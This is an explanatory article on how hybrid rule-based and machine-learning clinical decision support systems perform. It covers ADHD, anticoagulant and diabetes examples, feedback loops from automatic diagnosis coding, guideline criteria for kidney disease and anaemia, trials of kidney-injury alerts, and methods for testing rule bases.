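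In *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence*, Chen, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2023) retrained the tree and compared the system's answers with the clinicians' diagnoses for 501 patients.

| Clinicians' diagnosis | System | Yes | No | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD (236 patients) | Rules alone | 57 | 6 | 173 |
| | Tree alone | 207 | 29 | 0 |
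| | Both must agree | 52 | 6 | 178 |
| No ADHD (265 patients) | Rules alone | 32 | 109 | 124 |
| | Tree alone | 96 | 169 | 0 |
| | Both must agree | 26 | 109 | 130 |

Requiring the rules and the tree to agree removed 6 of the rules' 32 false positives and none of their 6 missed cases, and it sent 5 correctly diagnosed patients to an expert. The tree wrongly answered "yes" for 36% of the patients without ADHD, so if its errors had been independent of the rules' errors, it would have repeated about 12 of the 32 false positives, but it repeated 26. It missed 12% of the patients with ADHD, so it would have repeated about one of the rules' 6 misses, but it repeated all of them.

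The two halves can share the same mistakes because both use the DIVA interview. The rules depend on DIVA scores, and the tree uses only two variables, the DIVA scores for inattention in adulthood and in childhood. The clinicians who made the reference diagnoses also had the DIVA results. If an interviewer scored a patient wrongly, the rules, the tree and the reference diagnosis could all be wrong, and the study would count the result as correct.

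Without the DIVA scores, the tree's accuracy on patients it had not seen fell from 75% to 62%, while answering "no" for everyone would be right 53% of the time. A second opinion that used only the questionnaires would therefore be more independent but quite weak. Because both halves need the DIVA scores, senior clinicians still have to conduct the interview with this system.

The researchers' figure of 93.6% accuracy counts all 308 referrals to an expert as correct. By that measure, a program that referred everyone would score 100%. Among the 193 patients for whom the system gave an answer, it was right 83.4% of the time. It was right in 109 of the 115 cases where it ruled out ADHD, but in only 52 of the 78 where it diagnosed it, so it is much better at ruling ADHD out than at confirming it.

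### A pharmacy system that accepts a flag from either half

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, September 2026) reported the opposite design. The system, developed in Seoul, reviews prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. A missed error is dangerous because too high a dose can cause serious bleeding and too low a dose can allow a stroke.

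The rule base has 44 rules about the patient, such as age, weight and kidney function, and 1,129 rules about interactions between drugs. The learned model is built with CatBoost, which uses decision trees. The researchers trained it on 75,200 prescriptions from one hospital, including 812 in which pharmacists had intervened, and added 435 from pilot testing. If a prescription breaks a rule, the system sets its risk to 1. Otherwise it uses the model's probability. Alerts go to a pharmacist, who decides whether to contact the prescriber.

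The researchers then tested the finished system at the original hospital (A) and, without retraining, at two others (B and C). At least two pharmacists reviewed every anticoagulant prescription from the chosen days.

| Hospital and period | Prescriptions | Alerts | Needed intervention | Positive predictive value | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two days in 2024 | 466 | 88 | 12 | 13.6% | 83.3% |
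| B, September 2024 | 966 | 310 | 82 | 26.5% | 74.2% |
| C, September 2024 | 417 | 117 | 22 | 18.8% | 75.9% |
| C, one day in December 2024 | 31 | 7 | 4 | 57.1% | 88.9% |

The system flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed intervention, but pharmacists also had to look at 402 alerts that led to no intervention. Although the measured sensitivity was 100%, hospital A had only 12 cases, so the true figure there could be as low as 73.5%. The researchers do not report whether the pharmacists knew which prescriptions the system had flagged. If they did, they may have looked harder at those.

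The published counts also give a rough estimate of how often the two halves flag the same prescription. At hospital A, the rules flagged 67 prescriptions and the model flagged 23, but there were only 88 alerts in total, so both flagged the same prescription only twice. Across all four tests, both flagged the same prescription in 15 of 522 alerts. If the system had required both halves to agree, as the ADHD system does, it would have missed at least 105 of the 120 errors.

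The two halves use different sources of knowledge. The rules come from product labelling and drug databases, while the model is fitted to what pharmacists at one hospital chose to correct. An error that those pharmacists never noticed would be absent from the model's training labels, but a rule could still catch it. The researchers do not break down the 120 errors by which half found them, so some of the model's separate alerts may be noise. At hospital B the model produced 39% of alerts, a share the researchers attribute to missing laboratory results.

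### When both halves use the same blood results

Laboratory rules for primary care are closer to the ADHD case. If the 68-year-old woman had eaten before her glucose test, the rule would still accept the reading of 133, and a learned model that uses the same reading would raise its probability of diabetes. Their agreement would add no evidence, because both rely on the same misleading number. A second measurement, such as HbA1c, would add evidence because one breakfast barely changes it.

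Rules and models can converge even when every result is correct. Doctors diagnose diabetes by applying the guideline's thresholds, so a model fitted to their diagnoses tends to recover those thresholds. *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support System for Enhanced Diabetes Diagnosis and Management* (Rehman, Rehan and Khalid, 2026) takes a weighted average of the outputs of two decision trees, one from endocrinologists and one learned. Both trees split at an HbA1c of 6.5% and a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL. The hybrid matched endocrinologists in 98.8% of 648 test cases, but endocrinologists use the same two thresholds, so this agreement mostly measures how well the program reproduces the guideline.

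The learned tree contains one mistake that a rule could catch. It classifies patients above both thresholds as having prediabetes if their body mass index is 25 or less, although the guideline's thresholds do not depend on weight. Written rules can still help catch oddities that a model picks up from its training data, but they do not protect against a wrong blood result.

### Whether an expert system and a language model miss different cases

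An expert system holds knowledge that specialists have written down, and a language model learns from very large amounts of text, so the two ought to have different weaknesses. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared them on 36 difficult, unpublished cases, which the language models were unlikely to have seen in training. The expert system was DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s and which has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases. The researchers work in the laboratory that makes it. The language models were ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Each program listed 25 possible diagnoses.

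With laboratory results included, the correct diagnosis was on DXplain's list in 26 cases, on ChatGPT's in 23 and on Gemini's in 21. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also counted a case as solved if any version of the input, with or without laboratory results, produced the right diagnosis:

| | Cases solved | Cases missed | Missed cases that DXplain solved |
|---|---|---|---|
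| DXplain | 27 | 9 | – |
| ChatGPT-4 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 14 | 9 |

The language models together solved 6 of the 9 cases that DXplain missed. The three lists combined would therefore have included the correct diagnosis in 33 of 36 cases, though a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions. The misses still overlapped more than they would have by chance. DXplain missed 5 of the same cases as ChatGPT and 5 of the same cases as Gemini, compared with 3 and 3.5 if the errors were independent. These numbers are too small to put much weight on. DXplain also had more chances, because it had four versions of each case and the language models had only two.

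DXplain's misses had several causes, and only some are specific to expert systems. Its profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, counted a long history of pain too heavily against the diagnosis, and its profile of cryoglobulinaemia lacked a relevant antibody finding. A language model does not use those profiles and could get such cases right. But in a case of bleeding around the brain, any program relying on the description would probably struggle, because it included none of the classic findings and the scan was reported as showing no bleed. Feldman and colleagues suggest using each tool to question the other, for example by asking a language model to justify a diagnosis that DXplain missed, so that developers can correct the profile.

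Both language models date from early 2024, and newer ones have been only partly tested. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardised cases during 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the models often failed in diagnostic situations. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that, in a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, Gemini scored 97.4% on test questions, while two dedicated medical AI products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%. Neither study included an expert system like DXplain, so they cannot show whether current models and expert systems still miss different cases.

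### A model trained on an expert system's cases

In the 2018 system by Ravuri and colleagues, the neural network cannot be independent of the expert system, because the researchers trained it on cases simulated from the expert system's knowledge base. The simulator picked a disease, then assigned findings to an imaginary patient according to how often the knowledge base associated them with that disease. On simulated cases without laboratory results, drawn from 250 diseases, the network's first suggestion was right 92% of the time, against 71% for the expert system.

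This shows that the network had become better than the expert system at recovering the disease the simulator had picked. The test cases came from the same knowledge base as the training cases, so if the knowledge base gave a symptom the wrong frequency, the network learned the error and the test counted it as correct. The simulator also assumed that no diseases or findings exist outside the knowledge base. When the researchers added real intensive-care records for seven diseases to the training data, the network's first suggestion was right in 63% of the real test cases. They attribute the drop to noisy labels, and accuracy reached 99% when they used only two of the diseases, premature birth and bleeding beneath the skull, which are not hard to tell apart.

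### How written codes become training labels

A system that writes diagnosis codes can end up in the same position without anyone intending it. Developers first train a model on codes that people entered. The system then writes codes for new patients, and some are wrong. Unless the record stores where each code came from, the wrong codes look the same as the codes people entered. When the developers retrain the model on some of these records and test it on the rest, the errors count as correct answers both times, so its measured accuracy can stay high or even rise.

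Suppose doctors have recorded iron deficiency in 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results, and anaemia caused by chronic disease in the other 40. A program that assigns the most likely code would record iron deficiency for all of the next 100 patients with that pattern. A model trained only on those new records would learn that the pattern always means iron deficiency, and would not suggest chronic disease as the cause.

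Retraining can also remove the disagreement between the two halves. If a rule base has E55 (vitamin D deficiency) and E78 (lipid disorders) swapped, a model trained on older records still suggests a lipid disorder for patients with high cholesterol, and the mismatch could alert someone. After enough of the rule base's codes have entered the training data, the retrained model suggests vitamin D deficiency too.

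### What simulations of the loop have found

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated such a loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays from 1996 to 2019, using a model that predicted death. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctors believe it, they may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient then dies. The simulation therefore changed the recorded outcome from survival to death whenever a clinician trusted a false positive.

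When clinicians always trusted the model, its false positive rate kept rising with each update as more and more survivors crossed the cut-off. The AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, stayed about the same because the order of the patients hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

The simulation also shows that never updating the model is an unsatisfactory solution. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated every year on clean records, but better than one updated every year inside the loop. Old models lose accuracy because patients and medical practice change. Updating on only the most recent data can be a good idea after a change of record system, but in the simulation it made the loop worse than refitting the model on all data since the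 start did.

The loop was weaker when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. An automatically written code doesn't allow for that, so it corresponds to the case of complete trust. Coding is also worse because a missed diagnosis code leaves a sick patient recorded as healthy, whereas in the simulation a patient whom the model wrongly expected to live still died and was recorded correctly. Errors in coding can therefore accumulate in both directions.

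In the later paper *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe the end state as a model that predicts its own outputs instead of the labels of interest. They found that various learning techniques could not correct this because the errors in the labels are systematic.

A useful prediction can also make the records misleading. If an alert leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows someone with dangerous results who survived, and the next model learns to underestimate the danger of those results. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the use of models to predict death and acute kidney injury. HealthDay (2023) reports that they used 130,000 critical care admissions from two health systems, and that the model for predicting death lost 9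 to 39% of its specificity after retraining. The researchers also studied hospitals introducing one model after another or running two at once, and found no method of updating that worked in every situation. So a model can change the records developers use to build a different model, even if nobody retrains the first one.

The loop can start without software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how doctors' beliefs about who gets a disease affect whom they diagnose, and how summaries based only on diagnosed patients can then reinforce those beliefs. For example, if doctors rarely test young women for heart disease, the records will contain few young women with it, and a model trained on those records will rarely suggest it for them.

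### Ways to break the loop

Adam and colleagues' 2020 paper proposes watching for a sudden rise in sensitivity after a model goes into use, because such a rise may mean that the model is influencing the labels used to evaluate it. For retraining, the simplest remedy they tested was to leave out every patient the model had flagged. This worked nearly as well as an ideal method that removes only the wrong labels, and better than removing only the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident. They caution that the result may depend on their data. The remedy is also awkward for diagnosis codes, because after a few years almost all the recent patients with a disease would be missing from the training data.

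Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. For coding, that would mean storing whether a person or a program entered each code and, if a person did, whether they had already seen the program's suggestion. Otherwise, when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, the code would appear to be the doctor's own.

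Another possibility is to randomise some of the model's decisions, which Adam and colleagues reject because clinicians would not trust a model that treated similar patients differently. That objection is weaker for codes, because a practice could have coders work through a random sample of visits without seeing the software's output, and without changing anyone's treatment. This would take the coders' time, but it would supply labels that the software had not influenced. In a practice with the swapped table, coders would still assign E78 to the patients with high cholesterol in that sample.

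## When does meeting a guideline's criteria confirm a disease?

A rule base for primary care takes its thresholds from clinical guidelines, but a threshold is only part of what a guideline requires. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), part of its standards for 2026, requires a second abnormal result in most patients. KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), the international standard for kidney disease, requires evidence that the kidney problem has lasted at least three months. A rule that checks only the threshold will confirm the disease in some people who do not have it.

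The table compares three conditions that CureMD's model covers. The kidney threshold uses the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Laboratories calculate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The anaemia thresholds come from the World Health Organization.

| | Type 2 diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
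|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | HbA1c of 6.5%, fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL, or glucose of 200 two hours after a standard sugar drink | eGFR below 60, or at least 30 mg of albumin per gram of creatinine in the urine | Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 in men |
| Repeat testing | A second abnormal result | Repeat tests after an unexpected abnormal result | Not part of the definition |
| Duration | None | At least three months | None |
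| Symptoms | With classic symptoms, one glucose of 200 is enough | Not required | Not required |
| Pregnancy | Separate criteria | No separate criteria in the definition | Lower threshold |
| Acute illness | Can raise glucose | Can lower eGFR temporarily | Bleeding can lower haemoglobin quickly |
| Drugs | Some raise glucose | Some raise creatinine without harming the kidneys | Some suppress red cell production |
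| Cause | Type 1, type 2 or a rarer type | Diabetes, high blood pressure, inherited disease and others | Iron deficiency, chronic disease and others |

### Diabetes

The diabetes rule described earlier requires an abnormal fasting glucose and an abnormal HbA1c, but two abnormal results on the same test also meet the criteria if they come from different days. The American Diabetes Association gives the example of an HbA1c of 7.0% followed by one of 6.8%. A patient with those results has diabetes even if her fasting glucose stays below 126, but the rule would never confirm it. A rule for repeated results would not fit the CureMD format described in *A Hybrid AI and Rule-Based Decision Support System for Disease Diagnosis* (Maqsood, Sajid and colleagues, 2026), because its requirements have no dates and so cannot refer to an earlier result.

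The rule is too lenient for other patients, because illness and stress can raise glucose for a few days. HbA1c measures glucose attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, so changes to those cells from anaemia, a transfusion, dialysis or pregnancy, for example, make it unreliable. The error can go in either direction. A gene variant that 11% of Black Americans carry lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 percentage points in affected men, which would turn 7.0% into 6.2%. The association recommends diagnosing patients with unreliable HbA1c from glucose instead.

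Whether a result meets the criteria can also depend on the device. *Point-of-care HbA1c testing in a tertiary, university referral center* compared a rapid clinic test with the laboratory method in 339 patients who had no earlier diagnosis. The laboratory method found diabetes in ten of them. The rapid test put six patients in the diabetes range, but only four of those were among the ten. A program that maps both tests to the name "HbA1c" can no longer distinguish them when it applies its rules.

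Simply excluding glucose results from acutely ill patients can miss diabetes. In *Admission hyperglycemia, in-hospital glycemic management, and discharge outcomes in acute ischemic stroke*, 18 patients arrived with high glucose and no history of diabetes, and 15 of them had an HbA1c result. Nine results were in the diabetes range, four were in the prediabetes range, and two were normal. A rule that confirmed diabetes from the glucose would probably have been wrong for six of the 15, while a rule that ignored high glucose in sick patients would have missed the other nine. The sample is small, but it shows why the second test is useful.

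According to the American Diabetes Association, doctors may misdiagnose up to 40% of adults with new type 1 diabetes, for example as having type 2. Signs of type 1 include an age under 35, a low body weight and unexplained weight loss, and an antibody test usually settles the question. A rule that assigns E11, the code for type 2, from glucose results alone gets the type right mostly because type 2 is so much more common, and the type 1 patients it mislabels need insulin.

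### Chronic kidney disease

A patient who is dehydrated or seriously ill can have a low eGFR for a few weeks and then recover. KDIGO therefore warns doctors not to infer chronic disease from one abnormal result. They can establish the duration from old results, a repeat test after three months, a scan that shows shrunken kidneys, or a biopsy. A rule that reads only the latest creatinine uses none of this evidence, so it cannot distinguish acute from chronic disease. CureMD's learned model cannot either, because its single kidney class combines N17 (acute kidney failure) with N18 (chronic kidney disease).

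An eGFR rule also misses some people with chronic kidney disease. Someone with an eGFR of 75 has the disease if albumin has been leaking into their urine for three months, but the blood test alone won't show it.

Blood creatinine depends on muscle mass as well as kidney function. A bodybuilder can have a high level with healthy kidneys, and a frail person with little muscle can have a normal level with damaged ones. Repeating the test does not correct this, because the error is the same each time. Cystatin C, another blood marker, depends much less on muscle, and KDIGO recommends combining the two when creatinine alone is likely to be inaccurate and the result affects a decision.

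### Anaemia

Low haemoglobin establishes anaemia, but most of the codes in CureMD's anaemia class also specify the type. D50 is for iron deficiency anaemia, D63 for anaemia in chronic disease and D64 for other anaemias, and haemoglobin alone cannot distinguish between them. Confirming iron deficiency requires an iron test such as ferritin, and in an older patient the deficiency is usually a reason to look for bleeding in the bowel. If a program records iron deficiency from haemoglobin alone, a doctor may prescribe iron for a patient who is not short of it. D63 requires a judgement that the chronic disease is causing the anaemia, because a patient with kidney disease can also have an unrelated bleeding ulcer that could be the cause.

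### How often chance alone produces a low reading

A patient's creatinine varies from day to day even when her kidneys are stable. Suppose her true eGFR is 63 and her readings follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5%, or 3.15. A reading of 60 is then 0.95 standard deviations below her true value, so about 17% of her readings will be below 60. Two independent readings will both be below 60 about 3% of the time (0.17 × 0.17).

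The 5% is close to the measured variation in creatinine but a little low for eGFR. Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, pooled 37 studies and found that creatinine varies by 5.2% within one person. The usual equation for eGFR raises creatinine to the power of −1.209 over most of the relevant range, so a 1% change in creatinine changes eGFR by about 1.2%, and a 5.2% variation in creatinine becomes 6.3% in eGFR.

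Two studies measured how much eGFR varies when the same patients are tested repeatedly. Waikar, Rebholz and colleagues (2018), in *Biological Variability of Estimated GFR and Albuminuria in CKD*, took up to three blood samples within four weeks from each of 50 stable outpatients with kidney disease and found a variation of 6.5%. Rowe (2019), in *Biological variation of measured and estimated glomerular filtration rate*, tested 20 patients weekly for four weeks and found a variation of 5.3%. *Presence of early CKD-related metabolic complications predict progression of stage 3 CKD* found a higher variation, 14%, in the ordinary records of clinic patients, though that figure includes real changes in their kidneys as well as chance.

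| Source of the variation | Variation in eGFR | One reading below 60 | Two independent readings below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 5% | 17% | 2.9% |
| Rowe | 5.3% | 18% | 3.4% |
| Thöni and colleagues, converted from creatinine | 6.3% | 22% | 5.0% |
| Waikar and colleagues | 6.5% | 23% | 5.4% |
| Clinic records | 14% | 37% | 13% |

By Waikar and colleagues' figure, a single test would put this patient below the threshold nearly one time in four. Their laboratory measured all the samples within two days, so measuring samples months apart, as in ordinary practice, probably adds some variation.

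An automatic rule makes the problem worse because it runs on every new result. If the same patient has one test a year for five years and her true eGFR stays at 63, the chance of at least one reading below 60 is about 73%. If the code stays in the record, a rule that needs only one low reading will probably label her with chronic kidney disease within those five years. A rule that needs any two low readings at least 90 days apart, regardless of the results in between, would label her about 33% of the time. If the two low readings must be consecutive, the figure falls to about 18%.

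These details change how many people meet the criteria. *Prevalence, outcomes, and cost of chronic kidney disease in a contemporary population*, which covered 2.4 million patients in 11 countries, put the prevalence at 9.0% if one abnormal eGFR or urine result is enough, 7.0% if two are required at least 90 days apart, and 5.6% if every result between those two must also be abnormal. Some people counted in the 9.0% never had a second test, so the difference between 9.0% and 7.0% is not all false positives.

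Requiring two low readings also misses more patients whose true eGFR is below the threshold. If a patient's true eGFR is 57 and the variation is 6.5%, a single test misses her about 21% of the time, while a rule that needs two low readings out of two misses her about 37% of the time. The delay may do little harm, since she can have another test and KDIGO allows doctors to start treatment at the first abnormal result if other evidence makes chronic disease likely.

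Urine albumin varies far more than eGFR, so repeating the test is even more important. Waikar and colleagues found a variation of about 30% in the ratio that KDIGO uses, so a patient whose true ratio is 20 would exceed the threshold of 30 on about 8% of tests.

### What automatic kidney alerts did in hospitals

The best evidence on running a laboratory rule automatically comes from acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors can diagnose it from a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or 50% within seven days, and a hospital computer can check every new result for such a rise. Chance can trigger this rule too. Waikar and colleagues calculated that normal variation alone could raise a patient's creatinine from its usual 2.0 mg/dL to 2.32.

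*For Whom the Bell Tolls* summarises an early randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania that compared alerts for 1,201 patients with usual care for 1,192. The two groups did not differ in kidney function, dialysis or deaths, and doctors did not prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys to the patients with alerts.

The same lead researcher then ran a larger trial, reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), to test whether alerts reduced deaths, dialysis or worsening of the injury. From March 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomised 6,030 adult inpatients at four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals. The record system showed clinicians an alert for half of the patients. According to the NHS's summary of the paper, one of these outcomes occurred within 14 days in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of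 the usual-care group. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the results are compatible with at most a small benefit.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without, according to Physician's Weekly. The difference is large but comes from a small part of the trial and could be partly chance. It also doesn't show whether teaching status was the reason, since the two hospitals may differ from the other four in other ways. The alerts may have led doctors to change fluids or drugs that patients needed, and hospitals with fewer specialists on hand may have been slower to correct this. The review boards had waived individual consent partly because they thought an alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare, according to *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical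 costs*.

Later trials gave doctors recommended actions along with the alert. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this combination in 2,208 patients in China. Doctors diagnosed more kidney injury and treated it more actively, but patients did no better. In *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*, a trial with 200 patients, a similar package made no difference to kidney function, but the share of patients with a documented diagnosis rose from 25% to 40%.

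Alerts about a specific action may work better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) alerted doctors only when a patient with kidney injury was taking a drug that could make it worse (*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). The trial included more than 5,000 patients. The Hospitalist (2022) reported from a conference presentation that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. Because the benefit was confined to one subgroup, it needs to be tested in another trial before anyone relies on it.

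Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Mortality was no lower with alerts, but kidney injury progressed less often, and patients took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers afterwards. Dialysis and documentation of the diagnosis were both more common. The most consistent effect across these studies was an increase in recorded diagnoses, which occurred even in studies where patients did not benefit. A hospital therefore cannot treat an increase in recorded kidney disease as evidence that its rule is helping.

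### Diagnoses that the records miss

The case for automatic rules is that doctors leave many abnormal results without a diagnosis. In the 11-country study, 7.0% of people had two abnormal results, but 3.5% had a diagnosis code for chronic kidney disease. AstraZeneca, which sells a drug for kidney disease, supported that study and coordinated the data extraction, but other records show a similar gap.

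*InspeCKD* examined patients at risk of kidney disease in German primary care. Of the 128,429 with enough tests to apply the criteria, 24,179 met them, and 83.5% of those had no diagnosis code. *Differences in chronic kidney disease management based on identification and diagnosis* found that 61% of 20,488 people in a Swedish region who met the criteria had no code for chronic kidney disease or a related diagnosis. *Quantifying Time to Diagnosis of CKD in the United States* cites estimates that 14% of US adults have the disease and 90% of them are unaware of it.

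A test result in the diabetes range also doesn't always confirm the disease. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* used survey data on 27,437 people, of whom 3,467 had a diagnosis. Another 1,602 had an HbA1c or fasting glucose in the diabetes range but no diagnosis. The researchers rightly call these cases "likely" diabetes, because one abnormal result was enough to be counted and some of these people would have a normal result on a second test.

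A rule could find most of the German and Swedish patients from blood test results already in their records. It would also apply the same standard to every patient, including those whose doctor was busy with another problem that day.

How much these patients would gain from a diagnosis is less certain. In the Swedish data, 50% of people with a diagnosis had a urine albumin test, compared with 21% of those without one. But 47% of the undiagnosed were already taking the main type of blood pressure drug that protects the kidneys, compared with 51% of the diagnosed. The undiagnosed were also older, at 82 on average, and some doctors may have decided that a diagnosis would not change these patients' care. KDIGO notes that no trial has tested whether screening for kidney disease and treating it early improves outcomes, although a cost analysis suggested that screening American adults could be worthwhile.

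### Where automatic confirmation is defensible

Automatic confirmation is easiest to defend when laboratory values define the condition and the label implies nothing beyond them. Chronic kidney disease based on eGFR comes close, provided the rule requires the low eGFR to persist. *The Impact of Non-AKI eGFR Variability on CKD Progression* used a separate algorithm to remove readings from episodes of acute kidney injury, then required an eGFR below 60 on at least two occasions at least 90 days apart. A program could use the same method, check that no normal reading came in between, and record the stage of the disease without a cause. It would still be wrong about some people with unusual muscle mass, so it would be sensible to add a cystatin C test before the label becomes permanent.

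Diabetes without a stated type is also a reasonable candidate for automatic coding, if the rule accepts every valid pair of results. The rule would have to exclude pregnant patients and glucose results from hospital stays, and ignore HbA1c in patients with anaemia or on dialysis. A clinician, who can consider age, weight and symptoms, should decide whether to specify type 2. For anaemia, a rule can reliably record low haemoglobin, but the codes for iron deficiency anaemia (D50) and anaemia in chronic disease (D63) need evidence that a blood count does not contain. A single high glucose during an infection, or a single low eGFR, is only a reason to test again.

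Practices can also use rules to find patients without confirming a disease. *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease*, a British explainer, recommends that practices search their records for patients with two eGFR readings below 60 at least 90 days apart and no diagnosis code, then have clinicians review them. This gives most of the benefit of a rule that assigns codes automatically, because clinicians see the missed patients, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to review instead of leaving a wrong diagnosis in the record.

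Suppose the 68-year-old woman's yearly blood panel also showed an eGFR of 58. A one-value rule would write N18 into her record that day. A better program would look for earlier results, schedule another creatinine test in three months and ask for a urine albumin test now. She needs the urine test anyway, because the American Diabetes Association and KDIGO recommend checking for kidney disease as soon as a patient is diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

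## How are the rules tested and kept correct?

Suppose the 68-year-old woman's urine test shows 90 milligrams of albumin per gram of creatinine, three times KDIGO's threshold of 30. Her practice's rule base has three rules and converts each result into the rule's unit before comparing it with the rule's threshold.

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fasting glucose at least 126 mg/dL and HbA1c at least 6.5% | Diabetes |
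| 2 | HbA1c from 5.7% to 6.4% | Prediabetes |
| 3 | Urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio at least 30 mg/mmol | Raised albumin, repeat in three months |

This example has two deliberate faults. The first is that rule 3 sets its threshold at 30 mg/mmol instead of 30 mg/g. Since 30 mg/g is only about 3.4 mg/mmol, the threshold is nearly nine times too high, and the woman's ratio of 90 mg/g (about 10 mg/mmol) does not trigger the rule. The second is that no rule covers a patient whose glucose and HbA1c results conflict.

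### Checks before anyone uses the rules

The first check is to enter values at each threshold and just below it.

| Test patient | Answer expected from the guideline | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose 126, HbA1c 6.5% | Diabetes | Diabetes |
| Glucose 125, HbA1c 6.5% | Repeat the HbA1c | Nothing |
| Glucose 126, HbA1c 6.4% | Repeat the glucose | Prediabetes |
| Albumin ratio 29 mg/g | Normal | Nothing |
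| Albumin ratio 30 mg/g | Raised | Nothing |

The last row reveals the unit error only because the tester took the expected answers from the guideline. A tester who took them from rule 3 itself would enter 29 and 30 mg/mmol, see the rule switch on at 30, and mark the rule as correct.

The National Kidney Foundation gives laboratories a test table of this kind for the equation that converts creatinine into eGFR. The equation uses one formula for low creatinine and another for high, and in men the two meet at 0.90 mg/dL. An 18-year-old man should get an eGFR of 127 at 0.90 and 125 at 0.91. A program that applied the low-creatinine formula to both would return 127 each time. The table also includes patients under 18 and patients with no recorded age or sex, for whom the program should not calculate an eGFR.

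A second check compares the rules with each other. Thresholds divide each test's results into ranges, so a program can try every combination of ranges and list what the rules do for each one.

| | HbA1c below 5.7% | HbA1c 5.7 to 6.4% | HbA1c 6.5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose below 126 | Nothing | Prediabetes | Nothing |
| Glucose 126 or more | Nothing | Prediabetes | Diabetes |

The blank at the top right is the gap, because a patient with an HbA1c of 6.8% and a glucose of 118 gets no result, while a healthier patient with an HbA1c of 6.0% is labeled prediabetic. The blank at the top left is correct. A program can list the blanks, but someone who knows the guideline has to decide which ones are mistakes.

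The same search finds contradictory, redundant and unreachable rules, and these three rules have none. If rule 2 ran up to 6.5% instead of 6.4%, the rules would return both diabetes and prediabetes for a patient with a glucose of 126 and an HbA1c of exactly 6.5%. A fourth rule that confirmed diabetes at a glucose of 140 and an HbA1c of 7.0% would be redundant, because rule 1 already covers those patients. If someone typed rule 2 as "from 6.7% to 6.4%", it would be unreachable, because no value could satisfy it. With 20 tests and one threshold each there are over a million combinations, so for larger rule bases developers can compare the rules in pairs instead of searching every combination.

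A third check covers the test names and units that laboratories send. A developer lists every test code received in the past month, with its unit, the number of results and the median value. The developer can then see any code that matches no rule input. If one laboratory's median albumin ratio is nine times another's, the two are probably reporting in different units that the program treats as the same. This check would not find the error in rule 3, because the incoming results there are correct.

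The last check is to run the rules on old records and have a clinician review a sample of the charts. Suppose 2,000 patients have a urine albumin result and 600 of them are at 30 mg/g or above, but rule 3's mistaken threshold is so high that it flags only 170. A reviewer who opens 50 of the flagged charts finds raised albumin in all of them and misses the error. A sample of 50 unflagged charts would include about 12 patients whom the rule should have flagged.

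If a reviewer finds no errors in 50 charts, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. It takes about 300 charts without an error to be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%. CureMD's researchers report no such replay. Rules that screen a neural coder's output need the same checks.

### Rules that worked and then stopped

A rule can pass every check and fail later because something around it changed. Among the best-documented cases are four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had built its own record system. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated them in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. They used each rule's alert counts on normal days to estimate how many alerts it should have produced, then subtracted the actual number.

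| Alert | What changed | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Chlamydia screening, among many others | A software upgrade | A few days | 5,618 extra alerts (859,182 across all rules) |
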